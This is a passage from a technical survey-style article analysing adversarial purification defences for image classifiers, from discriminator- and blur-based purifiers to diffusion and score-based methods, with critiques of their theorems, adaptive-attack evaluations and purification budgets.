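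This step is mathematically sound, but it only raises the upper bound on accuracy. A classifier with 60% accuracy satisfies both the original bound and the raised one, and its accuracy could drop to 50% after purification without contradicting the theorem. Mao and colleagues add that a lower bound on accuracy cannot fall, because extra information can't hurt. This is true of a predictor that can ignore the extra information, but a fixed classifier that receives a different image cannot. In their tests, clean accuracy often fell as the purification budget grew.

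A more basic problem is that $Y^{(s)}$ carries no information about the class. In the contrastive loss, this "label" only marks which views come from the same image. The defender made the views, so the marks are known in advance and are the same whether the image shows a cat or a dog. The theorem's condition therefore fails.

One could instead take $Y^{(s)}$ to mean the natural structure of the clean image, which seems to be what Mao and colleagues have in mind. That could well reveal something about the class, but the purifier doesn't have it. It works from $X_{\text{adv}}$ with fixed networks, random numbers and unrelated images. By the data-processing inequality, nothing it computes from these can contain more information about the class than $X_{\text{adv}}$ already did:

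$$I(Y; X_{\text{pfy}}) \le I(Y; X_{\text{adv}}).$$

A purifier can still help, because the attacked image may contain plenty of information about the class that the classifier fails to use. How much it helps depends on the particular classifier and gradients, which the theorem does not cover.

### A discriminator's score

*AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) trains its surrogate so that the first claim holds. The surrogate is the output of a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell attacked images from clean ones using the activations of two layers of a frozen classifier. The training set also contains blends of each clean image with an exaggerated version of its attacked copy, and the target score depends on the blend. The discriminator therefore learns a score that falls gradually from attacked to clean images, and the purifier can lower it in small signed steps.

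This resembles the search in Tramèr's proof for a nearby input that the detector accepts, but the discriminator lacks the guarantee that the proof requires. It was trained on clean images, PGD examples and blends of the two, and its score on other inputs may be uninformative. It is also a neural network, so gradient steps that lower its score may simply be an adversarial attack on it.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their purified images may fall outside the distribution of clean data. They consider this an advantage when the method is combined with PixelDefend, which looks for more probable images, and the combination usually beat either method alone. A discriminator evidently cannot always undo an attack that it can detect. Used alone, it raised the accuracy of an ordinary SVHN network from 0.01% to 29.10%, but it raised that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network only from 0% to 1.35%,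 and that of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 51.64% to 52.65%.

### Similarity to a blurred copy

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, avoid training anything. They observed that blurring an attacked image tends to move its features roughly towards those of the clean image. Their purifier, also called ZeroPur, uses this in two stages:

1. It blurs the image and changes the unblurred pixels so that the two versions have more similar features. It repeats this ten times, with a fresh blur each time.
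2. It returns to the received image and takes 50 steps that move its features further in the direction found in the first stage. A penalty discourages large changes in the features as a whole.

The second claim can fail badly on clean images, as the first stage alone shows. Making clean images more like their blurred copies cut a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.10% to 49.56%. The same stage gave 58.82% under AutoAttack, higher than on clean images. The full method reached 92.56% on clean images and 69.62% under AutoAttack. The penalty is meant to limit how far clean images move, because moving them toward their blurred copies lowers accuracy.

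### The classifier's own confidence

Alfarra and colleagues' anti-adversary layer raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, so the second claim is false for this layer whenever that prediction is wrong. If the predicted class has probability $p_k > 1/2$, raising $p_k$ leaves less than half the probability for all the other classes together, so none of them can overtake it.

With more than two classes and $p_k$ below one half, a step could in principle raise $p_k$ and still change the label, for example if $p_k$ rose from 0.40 to 0.42 while another class rose from 0.35 to 0.45. But the objective does not favour the true class in such a case, and Croce and colleagues found that label changes were rare and disappeared with smaller steps.

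The layer keeps labels fixed even though, with the standard settings of two steps of 0.15 and no norm ball, it can change each pixel value by 0.30, nearly ten times the usual attack budget. Alfarra and colleagues reported that it raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% without changing its clean accuracy. Since the layer doesn't correct wrong predictions, the gain must come from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that still exist.

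Alfarra and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows about the layer can attack the classifier alone, because any input that fools the classifier also fools the defended system. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the defended system's, not a lower bound as they conclude.

### The loss summed over all classes

Wu and colleagues raise the cross-entropy loss for every class at once, a method they call hedge defence:

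$$\max_{x_{\text{pfy}}} \sum_{c=1}^{K} -\log p_c(x_{\text{pfy}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_{\text{pfy}} - x_{\text{adv}}\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}.$$

Attacking all the classes together is the same as moving the prediction as far as possible from one that gives every class equal probability. The proposed reason for the defender to do this is that adversarial training flattens the loss around the true class, so a wrong prediction should change more easily than a right one.

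Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional model. Suppose positive inputs belong to class A, but the classifier has learned to place the boundary at 0.5 instead of 0. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves a clean input from 1.2 to 0.2, which the classifier assigns to class B. For each unit the input increases, the score for A rises by 1 and the score for B falls by 10, so a defender who lowers the sum of the two scores moves the input back up to 1.2 and restores the correct label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the true class had the steeper slope, lowering the sum would move the input the wrong way.

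The rule in this model is not quite the one in the algorithm, however. The algorithm uses cross-entropy, which depends only on the difference $s$ between the two scores when there are two classes. With $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ for the probability of class A, the derivative of the summed loss is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\big(-\log p - \log(1-p)\big) = 2p - 1.$$

It is positive when the classifier predicts A and negative when it predicts B, so the purifier strengthens the existing prediction, as the anti-adversary layer does. In the example, $p$ is about 0.04 at 0.2, and the purifier moves the input down to −0.8. In this model, every correction comes from the algorithm's initial random jump inside the ball, which lands on the correct side of the boundary 35% of the time.

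With more classes, the objective can restore the correct label in more cases. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $c$ is $Kp_c - 1$. Suppose a ten-class network assigns probability 0.5 to one wrong class, 0.4 to the true class, and 0.0125 to each of the other eight. The objective then pushes up the scores of the two leading classes, with weights of 4 and 3, and pushes the rest down. Which of the two ends up ahead depends on how their scores respond to the pixels, so the steepness of the slope around the true class can affect the result.

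The measurements fit this dependence. On an adversarially trained network, the true class generally had the smaller slope when hedge defence corrected a prediction and the larger slope when it made a correct one wrong. For the best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, hedge defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. The gain was smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when a single success among nine attacks counted as a failure of the defence. On a network without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was zero with and without the defence.

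### Whether the attacker faces a trade-off

Defenders argue that an attacker who has to satisfy two objectives within one budget must do worse at the first. Shi and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker maximise

$$L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) - \beta L_{\text{aux}}(x_{\text{adv}}),$$

where a positive $\beta$ rewards a low surrogate loss. The attacks did no better than with $\beta = 0$. For reconstruction and label consistency, accuracy after purification rose as $\beta$ grew, and it also rose when $\beta$ was negative and the attacker tried to raise both losses.

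Mao and colleagues instead start with a constrained problem, maximising the classification loss while keeping the contrastive loss no higher than on clean images. They turn the constraint into a penalty with weight $\lambda$, which gives an objective of the same form. These are the results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50 attack steps.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy without purifier | Accuracy with purifier |
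|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.40% | 54.59% |
| 1 | 55.41% | 56.75% |
| 2 | 57.81% | 58.67% |
| 4 | 60.80% | 60.81% |
| 6 | 62.62% | 62.07% |
| 10 | 64.58% | 63.68% |

At $\lambda = 4$ the purifier no longer helps, and above that it does harm. But the attack is then so much weaker that the attacker would do better to ignore the purifier. Mao and colleagues call this a lose-lose situation and used the plain attack for the rest of their experiments.

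Taken literally, the third claim is already false at $\lambda = 4$, where many attacked images still fool the classifier and purification gives no net benefit. The table supports only the weaker claim that such images are harder to find, and even this depends on how well the attacker searched. An attacker who knows the defence can also run the oblivious attack and keep whichever example does more damage, so extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. Croce and colleagues therefore regard an adaptive attack that does worse than an oblivious one as a sign of a poor evaluation, and name the results of Mao and colleagues and of Hwang and colleagues as examples.

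Shi and colleagues themselves attribute their result to a poor search. They write that the auxiliary term obscures the gradient of the classification loss, which would explain why attacks got weaker whether $\beta$ was positive or negative. Mao and colleagues repeated their attack with 500 steps and got nearly the same figures, which suggests that it had converged, though possibly to a poor local maximum. They also compared one value of $\lambda$ at a time across the whole test set, whereas an attacker could try every value on each image, which can only lower the 54.59%.

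The joint objective is also the wrong one for the attacker. It rewards images that leave the purifier nothing to do, but the attacker only needs the purifier's output to be misclassified:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}} L(f(\pi(x + \delta)), y).$$

An attacker can also use an image with a high surrogate loss if lowering that loss leads to another wrong label. Croce and colleagues make the same point about a defence that corrects a network's internal activations. Corrections that aren't zero can still fail, although the defence's designers had argued that an attacker would need to drive them to zero.

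Running the purifier inside the attack is harder, because the gradient has to pass through dozens of optimisation steps. Wu and colleagues left their purifier out when generating adversarial examples because including it "can hugely worsen the performance of attacks". They regard this as the fairer test, and report that their method also withstood several attacks designed specifically against it. Attackers can avoid the difficulty with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the purifier as usual but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. Using BPDA and averaging over the purifier's randomness, Croce and colleagues found that Mao and colleagues' purifier made the network slightly less robust.

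Liu and colleagues repeated the penalty experiment on ZeroPur with weights up to 10,000 and found that the attacker did best with a weight of zero. They concluded that taking the defence into account did not help the attacker. But when they then ran BPDA on ZeroPur, the ResNet-18's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 69.62% under AutoAttack.

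## Using a model of clean data to choose among the candidates

A low surrogate loss does not tell a purifier which class to choose, but probability can help. If two clean inputs could both have led to the received image and one of them is far more common, the common one is the better guess. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$p(x \mid x_{\text{adv}}) \propto p(x_{\text{adv}} \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The prior $p(x)$ is a model of how probable each clean input $x$ is before the defender sees the received input $x_{\text{adv}}$. The likelihood $p(x_{\text{adv}} \mid x)$ is the probability that an attacker who started from $x$ would have produced $x_{\text{adv}}$. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each clean input given $x_{\text{adv}}$.

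A defender can learn a prior from a large collection of clean photographs. The likelihood is harder to learn because it describes how an attacker behaves, and most purifiers either assume a simple form for it or leave it out.

### How a noise model becomes a purification budget

The simplest assumption is that every perturbation in a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is equally likely and no others occur. The likelihood is then the same for every $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of the received input and zero for the rest (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The posterior is just the prior cut off at the edge of the ball, and the most probable clean input solves

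$$\max_x\; p(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{adv}}\| \le \varepsilon.$$

This is a hard purification budget. If the defender instead assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value, taking logarithms turns the likelihood into a squared-distance penalty:

$$\min_x\; -\log p(x) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - x_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2.$$

Any change is now allowed, but doubling its size quadruples the penalty. A small $\sigma$ keeps the answer close to the received input, while a large $\sigma$ lets the prior dominate.

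### Three answers to one received value

Suppose an input is a single number. Class A inputs cluster around 0 and class B inputs around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classes are equally common. The defender receives 0.45 and assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Variances add, so received values from either class have a variance of $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.1$ around that class's centre. The probability of class A is therefore

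$$\frac{e^{-0.45^2/0.2}}{e^{-0.45^2/0.2} + e^{-0.55^2/0.2}} = \frac{0.363}{0.363 + 0.220} \approx 0.62.$$

The posterior has two humps of equal width, one at 0.045 with 62% of the probability and one at 0.945 with 38%. A purifier has to turn this into a single output, and there are three common ways to do so.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Most probable input (maximum a posteriori, or MAP) | about 0.045, in class A |
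| Posterior mean | about 0.38, which belongs to neither cluster |
| Posterior sample | near 0.045 with probability 0.62, near 0.945 with probability 0.38 |

The mean has the lowest expected squared error, but the prior density at 0.38 is less than a thousandth of its value at 0, so a classifier trained on clean inputs was trained on almost no examples like it. A sample is always realistic but gives the wrong class more often than MAP does. If the assumptions hold, MAP's answer, A, is right 62% of the time, while a single sample is right $0.62^2 + 0.38^2 = 53\%$ of the time. Taking a majority vote over the labels of many samples brings accuracy back to 62%.

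A less obvious weakness of MAP is that it compares the heights of the humps rather than the probability they contain. If one class had 30% of the probability in a hump of width 0.02 and the other had 70% in a hump of width 0.1, the narrow hump would be about twice as high, so MAP would choose the less likely class.

### The attacker does not draw from the noise model

Suppose the clean input was 0.80, an unusual but genuine member of class B, and an attacker subtracted 0.35. The received value is still 0.45, so every calculation above is unchanged. MAP still returns 0.045, which is 0.755 away from the clean input, more than twice as far as the attacker moved it.

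Class A becomes the better guess below 0.5. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would push an input at 0.80 below that point only 16% of the time, but an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can do it every time. The figure of 0.62 is an average over inputs and noise, so it is no reassurance about the cases an attacker selects.

A hard budget of 0.35 has the same problem. The ball around 0.45 runs from 0.10 to 0.80, so it contains the clean input, but it contains 16% of class A and only 2% of class B. The probability of class A rises to 87%.

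The mismatch grows with the number of pixels. For a linear classifier with $d$ input values, a perturbation aligned with the weights shifts the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as typical Gaussian noise of the same length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55.

Writing the attacker's behaviour into the likelihood does not fix this. No fixed likelihood is right, because the attacker can respond to whichever one the defender adopts. Suppose the attacker always moves inputs by 0.35 towards the other class. A received 0.45 must then have started at 0.10 or 0.80, and the prior makes class A 82% likely. But if the attacker moves an input only when the move will carry it across the boundary at 0.5, the attacker leaves 0.10 alone, and a received 0.45 is almost certainly an attacked member of class B. If the defender therefore starts answering B for 0.45, the attacker has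 a reason to move 0.10 there.

*NAPPure* (2025) points out that most purifiers do not model how an adversarial example was produced. They treat it as a poor-quality image and make it more probable, an approach that *NAPPure* considers specific to additive perturbations.

### Searching for a more probable image nearby

PixelDefend takes the hard-budget version almost literally. Song and colleagues maximise $p(x)$ within an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the received image, using a PixelCNN as the prior. This network orders the colour values row by row and predicts each one from those before it, so the probability of the whole image is a product:

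$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

They assume that adversarial examples lie where clean images are rare, and that no classifier is reliable there. On CIFAR-10, every attack they tried that could change pixel values by up to 8 levels systematically lowered the probabilities the PixelCNN assigned to images, although the PixelCNN had been trained without attacked images or the classifier. Random noise also lowered these probabilities but reduced accuracy much less, so a low probability indicates that an image is unusual, not that the classifier has mislabeled it.

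Finding the most probable image in the ball is intractable, and Song and colleagues found that even gradient-based optimisers struggled. PixelDefend settles for a greedy search:

1. Go to the next colour value, starting at the top left.
2. Compute the PixelCNN's probabilities for all 256 levels, given the values already chosen.
3. Pick the most probable level within the purification budget, and move on.

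Greedy search may not find the most probable image. Suppose the first value has two options, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Greedy search picks the first option and ends with an image of probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, missing one of probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. When several clean images are plausible, PixelDefend returns only one, and its choices near the top of the image constrain everything below. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later broke the defence.

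Defense-GAN represents clean data as a set of possible images instead of assigning each a probability. With $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from a code $z$, Samangouei and colleagues search for

$$\min_z \|G(z) - x_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2$$

by gradient descent from several random starting points. The classifier receives $G(z)$ for the best $z$ found. The squared distance corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood. There is no term for how probable $z$ is, so a rare image counts as much as a common one, and no limit on how far the output may move.

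If the generator could produce exactly the clean inputs and the search never failed, this projection would be the nearest-class rule under the $\ell_2$ norm, with the same guarantee for well-separated classes. According to the theory that Samangouei and colleagues cite, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generator output shrinks to zero with enough capacity and successful training. This result covers only clean images, so it is still a hypothesis that the projection also removes adversarial perturbations.

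Projecting a 784-pixel image onto a flat 100-dimensional surface removes most of a random perturbation, keeping on average only 100/784, or 13%, of its squared length. But it removes none of a perturbation that an attacker makes along the surface. In the one-number example, suppose the generator can produce anything from −0.2 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1.2. Projection then turns 0.45 into 0.2, the nearest available value, which again puts the attacked class B input in class A.

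### Scores, denoising and diffusion models

Both methods need either a probability for each image or a generator. Newer purifiers instead use the score, the gradient of the log-density. It gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and a network can learn it without computing a probability.

Let $Y = X + \sigma\Xi$ be a clean image $X$ plus Gaussian noise of known size, and let $p_\sigma$ be the density of $Y$. Averaging over all the clean images that could have produced a noisy image $y$ gives

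$$\nabla_y p_\sigma(y) = \int \frac{x - y}{\sigma^2}\, p(y \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx.$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the weights inside the integral into posterior probabilities, and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y).$$

The left side is the posterior mean, which is the denoised image with the lowest expected squared error. Training a denoiser on clean images with artificial noise is therefore enough to learn the score. In the one-number example with $\sigma = 0.3$, the score at 0.45 is −0.725, so the posterior mean is $0.45 - 0.09 \times 0.725 \approx 0.38$, as before. This value belongs to no class, so even an optimal denoiser can return an input outside every class.

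Diffusion models avoid the in-between answers by denoising in many small steps. Their forward process shrinks an image slightly and adds noise, so that at time $t$

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t)}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from one at the start to nearly zero, leaving almost pure noise. The reverse process goes back in steps of some small length $h$:

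$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h\,\big(x(t) + 2 s_\theta(x(t), t)\big) + \sqrt{\beta h}\;\xi.$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the learned score, $\beta$ sets the rate of noising, and $\xi$ is fresh noise. Each step undoes a little of the shrinking, follows the score towards more probable images, and adds some randomness. The process generates a new image if it starts from pure noise, but if it starts from a partly noised image, it generates a clean image that could have led to it. With an exact score and very small steps, this clean image is a sample from the posterior, not the posterior mean.

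### Adding noise to the attack and removing both

DiffPure (Nie, Guo et al., 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*) runs the forward process of a diffusion model on the received image up to a time $t^*$, which should add enough noise to hide the perturbation. It then runs the reverse process back to time zero.

The output is a posterior sample computed as if the noised image were a clean image plus Gaussian noise, although it also contains the attack. In the one-number example, adding noise of standard deviation 0.3 to an input of 0.45 and sampling a clean origin gives class A about 56% of the time and class B 44%. The attacked input at 0.80 now has some chance of being classified correctly, whereas it had none under MAP. But an untouched input at 0.80 comes back as class A 19% of the time.

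*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that this randomness is what protects such systems. They make the attacker miss the most effective direction rather than flattening the loss around an image, as adversarial training does.

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. One compares the distribution of noised clean images, $p_t$, with that of noised adversarial images, $q_t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how different two distributions are, falls as $t$ grows unless they are already equal:

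$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0.$$

Nie and colleagues take this to mean that noise removes the perturbations. This holds for the collection as a whole, but the theorem doesn't cover whether each image keeps its correct label. If an attack turned every cat into a natural-looking dog and every dog into a natural-looking cat, in equal numbers, the clean and adversarial distributions would be identical before any noise was added, with a divergence of zero, even though every label would be wrong.

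The other theorem limits the distance from the purified image to the clean one. If the learned score never exceeds $C_s/2$ in length, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|x_{\text{pfy}} - x\|_2 \le \|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s,$$

where $\gamma$ is half the total amount of noising up to $t^*$ and $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$ and the number of pixels. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so this bound favours little noise while the divergence result favours a lot. Nie and colleagues conclude that the best $t^*$ lies in between.

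The bound is always at least as large as the attack, and it is smallest when $t^*$ is zero and the purifier does nothing. It therefore never guarantees that purification brings an image closer to the original. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\alpha(t^*) = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the middle term alone is about 27, over seven times the average distance that Liu and Wei measured after diffusion purification.

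Nguyen and colleagues prove a different kind of bound for their own diffusion purifier, showing that its output lies in a ring-shaped region around the clean image. The ring's inner edge sets a minimum distance between the two, which is consistent with Liu and Wei's finding that purified images end up some way from the originals.

### Optimising the posterior directly

Instead of simulating the reverse process, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, start from the MAP problem and change the image by gradient descent. Their method, Score-Opt, needs something to stand in for $-\log p(x)$, which a diffusion model does not readily provide. They use the denoising error

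$$L_{\text{Diff}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \|D(x + \sigma_t \epsilon) - x\|_2^2,$$

where $D$ is the diffusion model's denoiser. The purifier adds noise to the current image, denoises it, and measures how far the result is from where it began. For a typical clean image with a little noise, the denoiser should land close by. The loss comes from an upper bound on a divergence from the prior. But Zhang and colleagues weight all noise levels equally, for convenience and because it works better, so what they minimise is no longer exactly that bound.

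They are open about the likelihood, writing that they have no information about it and need a heuristic. They try three.

The simplest option is to follow the prior alone. The received image then matters only as the starting point, and the search moves toward a peak of the prior, which Zhang and colleagues hope will belong to the right class. After enough steps, however, the images lost their original content, and accuracy fell sharply on both clean and attacked images. In the one-number example, such a search ends at 0 whether it starts from 0.2, 0.3 or 0.45.

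The next option, the Gaussian penalty $\lambda\|x - x_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2$, kept clean accuracy high but greatly reduced robust accuracy, and the results depended heavily on $\lambda$. It penalizes pixel changes whether they remove the perturbation or part of the picture, so a strong penalty preserves both.

Their preferred version compares denoised images instead:

$$\|D(x + \sigma_t\epsilon_1) - D(x_{\text{adv}} + \sigma_t\epsilon_2)\|_2^2.$$

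The purifier is now penalized only for changes that survive denoising, so it can freely remove anything the denoiser would have removed. With this term, both accuracies levelled off as the number of steps grew. The term also limits the method, because it protects a perturbation that survives denoising as much as it protects the picture's real content.

One form of Score-Opt updates the image itself. The other is faster because it updates a noised copy and denoises it in a single step at the end. Both forms return one image. When several clean inputs are plausible, the starting point and the random noise during the updates determine which one the result approaches, though it may stop between them.

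### Learning what perturbations look like

If attacks are not Gaussian, a defender can try to learn what they are like. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, keep the diffusion prior and add a model of perturbations, $p_{\text{pert}}$. Their method, AAOpt, minimises an objective of the form

$$-\log p_\theta(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pert}}(x - x_{\text{adv}}).$$

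The second term rewards a purified image if what the purifier removed looks like an attack. The perturbation model is also a diffusion model. To train it, Wesego and Rooshenas generate adversarial examples, subtract the clean images, add noise to the differences, and train a network to predict that noise.

This likelihood is more informative than a Gaussian because perturbations from gradient attacks share patterns, which Gong and colleagues' denoiser also exploited. However, it reflects only the kinds of attacks in its training set. *TARO*, a later paper by the two researchers, acknowledges this dependence.

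The objective also treats the perturbation as independent of the image, since $p_{\text{pert}}$ receives only the difference between the attacked input and the candidate clean image, whereas a real attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the classifier. In the one-number example, if $p_{\text{pert}}$ has learned that attacks are always +0.35 or −0.35, equally often, it correctly narrows the origin of 0.45 to 0.10 or 0.80. Both are equally likely under $p_{\text{pert}}$, so the choice depends on the prior, with 82% for class A, and AAOpt's objective still favours the wrong answer when the original input was 0.80.

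### Combining several noise levels

*TARO* changes the prior instead. A denoiser at a high noise level keeps the broad structure of an image and tends to suppress the attack, but loses detail. At a low noise level it keeps the detail and more of the attack. Wesego and Rooshenas therefore denoise the current image at two or three levels and combine the results. With $u_c$ for the high-noise (coarse) result and $u_f$ for the low-noise (fine) one, the target is

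$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

The purifier takes a step towards this target and repeats. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the target is a blend of the two results. Values above 1, which put the target beyond the fine result, worked better in the paper's experiments. In the one-number example, denoising 0.45 gives 0.38 at a noise level of 0.3 and 0.26 at a level of 0.1. With $\gamma = 1.5$ the target is about 0.20, closer to the class A cluster than either denoised value.

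Wesego and Rooshenas derive the combination from a product of experts, which multiplies the densities for different noise levels, each raised to some power. The powers are normally positive. With $\gamma > 1$ the combined density becomes

$$p_\gamma(x) \propto \frac{p_f(x)^{\gamma}}{p_c(x)^{\gamma - 1}},$$

which favours images that are more probable at the fine level than at the coarse one. Dividing by a density does not always leave something that can be normalised. Their appendix shows that it does locally, under a Gaussian approximation, if the fine density is at least as sharply peaked in every direction as the coarse one.

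They also prove a result about the error of the target. If each denoised image equals the ideal image plus a systematic error $b$ and a random error that averages to zero, the expected squared error is

$$\|b_c + \gamma(b_f - b_c)\|_2^2$$

plus a term for the random errors. Going past the fine result can cancel a systematic error that the two share. With $b_c = 0.3$ and $b_f = 0.1$, setting $\gamma = 1.5$ removes it entirely. With $b_c = -0.1$ and $b_f = 0.1$, the same setting doubles it to 0.2. Since nobody knows the errors for a given attacked image, the result explains why $\gamma$ matters without determining it, and Wesego and Rooshenas choose it on validation data. Large values also magnify random disagreement between the levels, which they counter with an optional penalty on the differences between the denoised images.

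The basic version has no likelihood or norm ball, so, as in Score-Opt's simplest form, only the starting point and the limited number of steps tie the result to the received image. Each denoised image estimates a posterior mean, so early targets can lie between classes when several clean inputs are plausible. A hybrid version adds AAOpt's perturbation model.

### Searching for a peak inside a ball

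PurSAMERE returns to an explicit limit, an $\ell_2$ ball around the received image. Inside it, Hoang and colleagues minimise nearly the same denoising error as Score-Opt, divided by the noise variance:

$$R(x; \sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_\Xi\, \big\|x - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = x + \sigma\Xi]\big\|_2^2.$$

They work out what this quantity measures when the noise is small. With $s$ for the score and $d$ for the number of values,

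$$R(x; \sigma) = d + \sigma^2 \|s(x)\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\, \text{tr}(\nabla s(x)) + O(\sigma^3).$$

The second term is zero wherever the log-density has zero slope, both at peaks and in the valleys between them. The third term measures the log-density's curvature, which is negative at peaks and positive in valleys. In the one-number example, it is about −100 at each peak and +2,400 in the valley at 0.5. A purifier that only searches for a zero score could stop in the valley, whereas minimising $R$ moves the input away from it.

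The formula also has a consequence that Hoang and colleagues do not discuss. The score is zero at a peak, so $R$ there depends only on the curvature. If the ball contains two peaks, $R$ is lowest at the narrower one, no matter how little probability that peak holds.

The search runs through 232 noise levels, from large to small. At each level it moves to a nearby point where $R$ is higher, computes the gradient there, then goes back and uses that gradient to step downhill. This technique, called sharpness-aware minimisation, is meant to avoid narrow false minima, and it may partly offset the preference for narrow peaks. Hoang and colleagues estimate $R$ from four draws of noise and fix the random numbers in advance, so a given input always produces the same output.

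Their recovery theorem concerns a region $D$ of the input space and requires that:

- the learned score is linear, apart from a constant, on each of a fixed set of regions that includes $D$, and its rate of change has one limit that holds at all noise levels;
- the score is the gradient of the logarithm of some density;
- this log-density curves downward throughout $D$ by at least a fixed amount $\mu$, and its peak lies at least $\sqrt{d}\,\varrho$ inside the boundary, for some number $\varrho$ larger than the noise level.

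The minimiser of $R$ over the part of $D$ that lies at least that far inside is then within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2C}}{\sigma\mu} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{8}\Big(\frac{\varrho}{\sigma} - 1\Big)^2\Big)$$

of the peak, where $C$ does not depend on $\sigma$. The distance shrinks extremely fast as the noise level falls.

Hoang and colleagues call the conditions idealised, and two of them are hard to satisfy together. To keep the regions the same at every noise level $\sigma$, they suggest a score of the form $\gamma_\theta(x)/\sigma$, where $\gamma_\theta$ is a network. But the rate of change of this score grows without bound as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which the first condition rules out. Both conditions can hold if $\sigma$ has a positive minimum, as in their experiments, but then $\sigma$ cannot approach zero.

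The theorem recovers a peak of the learned density, and clean inputs are rarely at a peak. An input at 0.80 is 0.2 away from its class's peak. The theorem also takes the region $D$ as given and does not require it to contain the clean input. In the one-number example, a ball large enough to hold both peaks gives them almost the same $R$. At a small noise level, descent from 0.45 then leads to the peak at 0, because the attacker chose a starting point on that side of the valley.

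## Choosing how far the purified input may move

PurSAMERE searches for a peak of the learned density inside a ball around the received image. The ball must be large enough to contain the right peak and small enough to exclude the wrong one. Every purifier requires some version of this choice. Some have an explicit purification budget, and others limit the movement by how much noise they add or how many steps they take.

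### Reaching the clean input but not another class

The ball around $x_{\text{adv}}$ is certain to contain $x$ only if $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$. If an attacker raises a colour value from 100 to 108 and the purification budget is 6 levels, the purifier can bring the value back no further than 102. But a larger budget also lets the purifier go further in the wrong direction. By the triangle inequality,

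$$\|x_{\text{pfy}} - x\| \le \|x_{\text{pfy}} - x_{\text{adv}}\| + \|x_{\text{adv}} - x\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{pfy}} + \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}.$$

Mao and colleagues let the purifier move the input by twice the attack budget, or 16 levels for an attack of 8. The purifier could then move the same value from 108 up to 124, leaving the output as far as 24 levels from the clean image. If nobody attacked the image, the purifier may still move it by 16 levels, twice as far as an attacker could.

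The distance between classes gives an upper limit on the budget. Suppose clean inputs of different classes are at least $D$ apart. Every clean input of a wrong class is then at least $D - \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ from the received input, so the purifier can reach $x$ but no clean input of another class if

$$\varepsilon_{\text{adv}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{pfy}} < D - \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}.$$

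A purification budget between $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ and $D - \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ exists only when $D > 2\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$, where $D$ is the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. The same condition makes the label recoverable. Yang and colleagues measured a smallest distance of 54 levels on the CIFAR-10 training set, so for an attack of 8 levels the budget can range from 8 up to 46, and 16 is well within that range.

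A budget in this range does not guarantee the right label, because the purifier's output may not be a clean input. The attack worked only because the classifier misclassifies some inputs within 8 levels of $x$, and the purifier may return another of them.

The lower limit also rises if the purifier's target is something other than $x$. Hoang and colleagues assume that their ball contains a peak of the density. If the right peak is a distance $r$ from $x$, the budget must be at least $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}} + r$ to guarantee reaching it. In the one-number example, the clean input at 0.80 is 0.20 from its peak and the attacker moved it by 0.35, so the purifier needs a budget of 0.55. The wrong peak is 0.45 from the received input, so every ball that contains the right peak also contains the wrong one.

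### When the attack and the purifier use different norms

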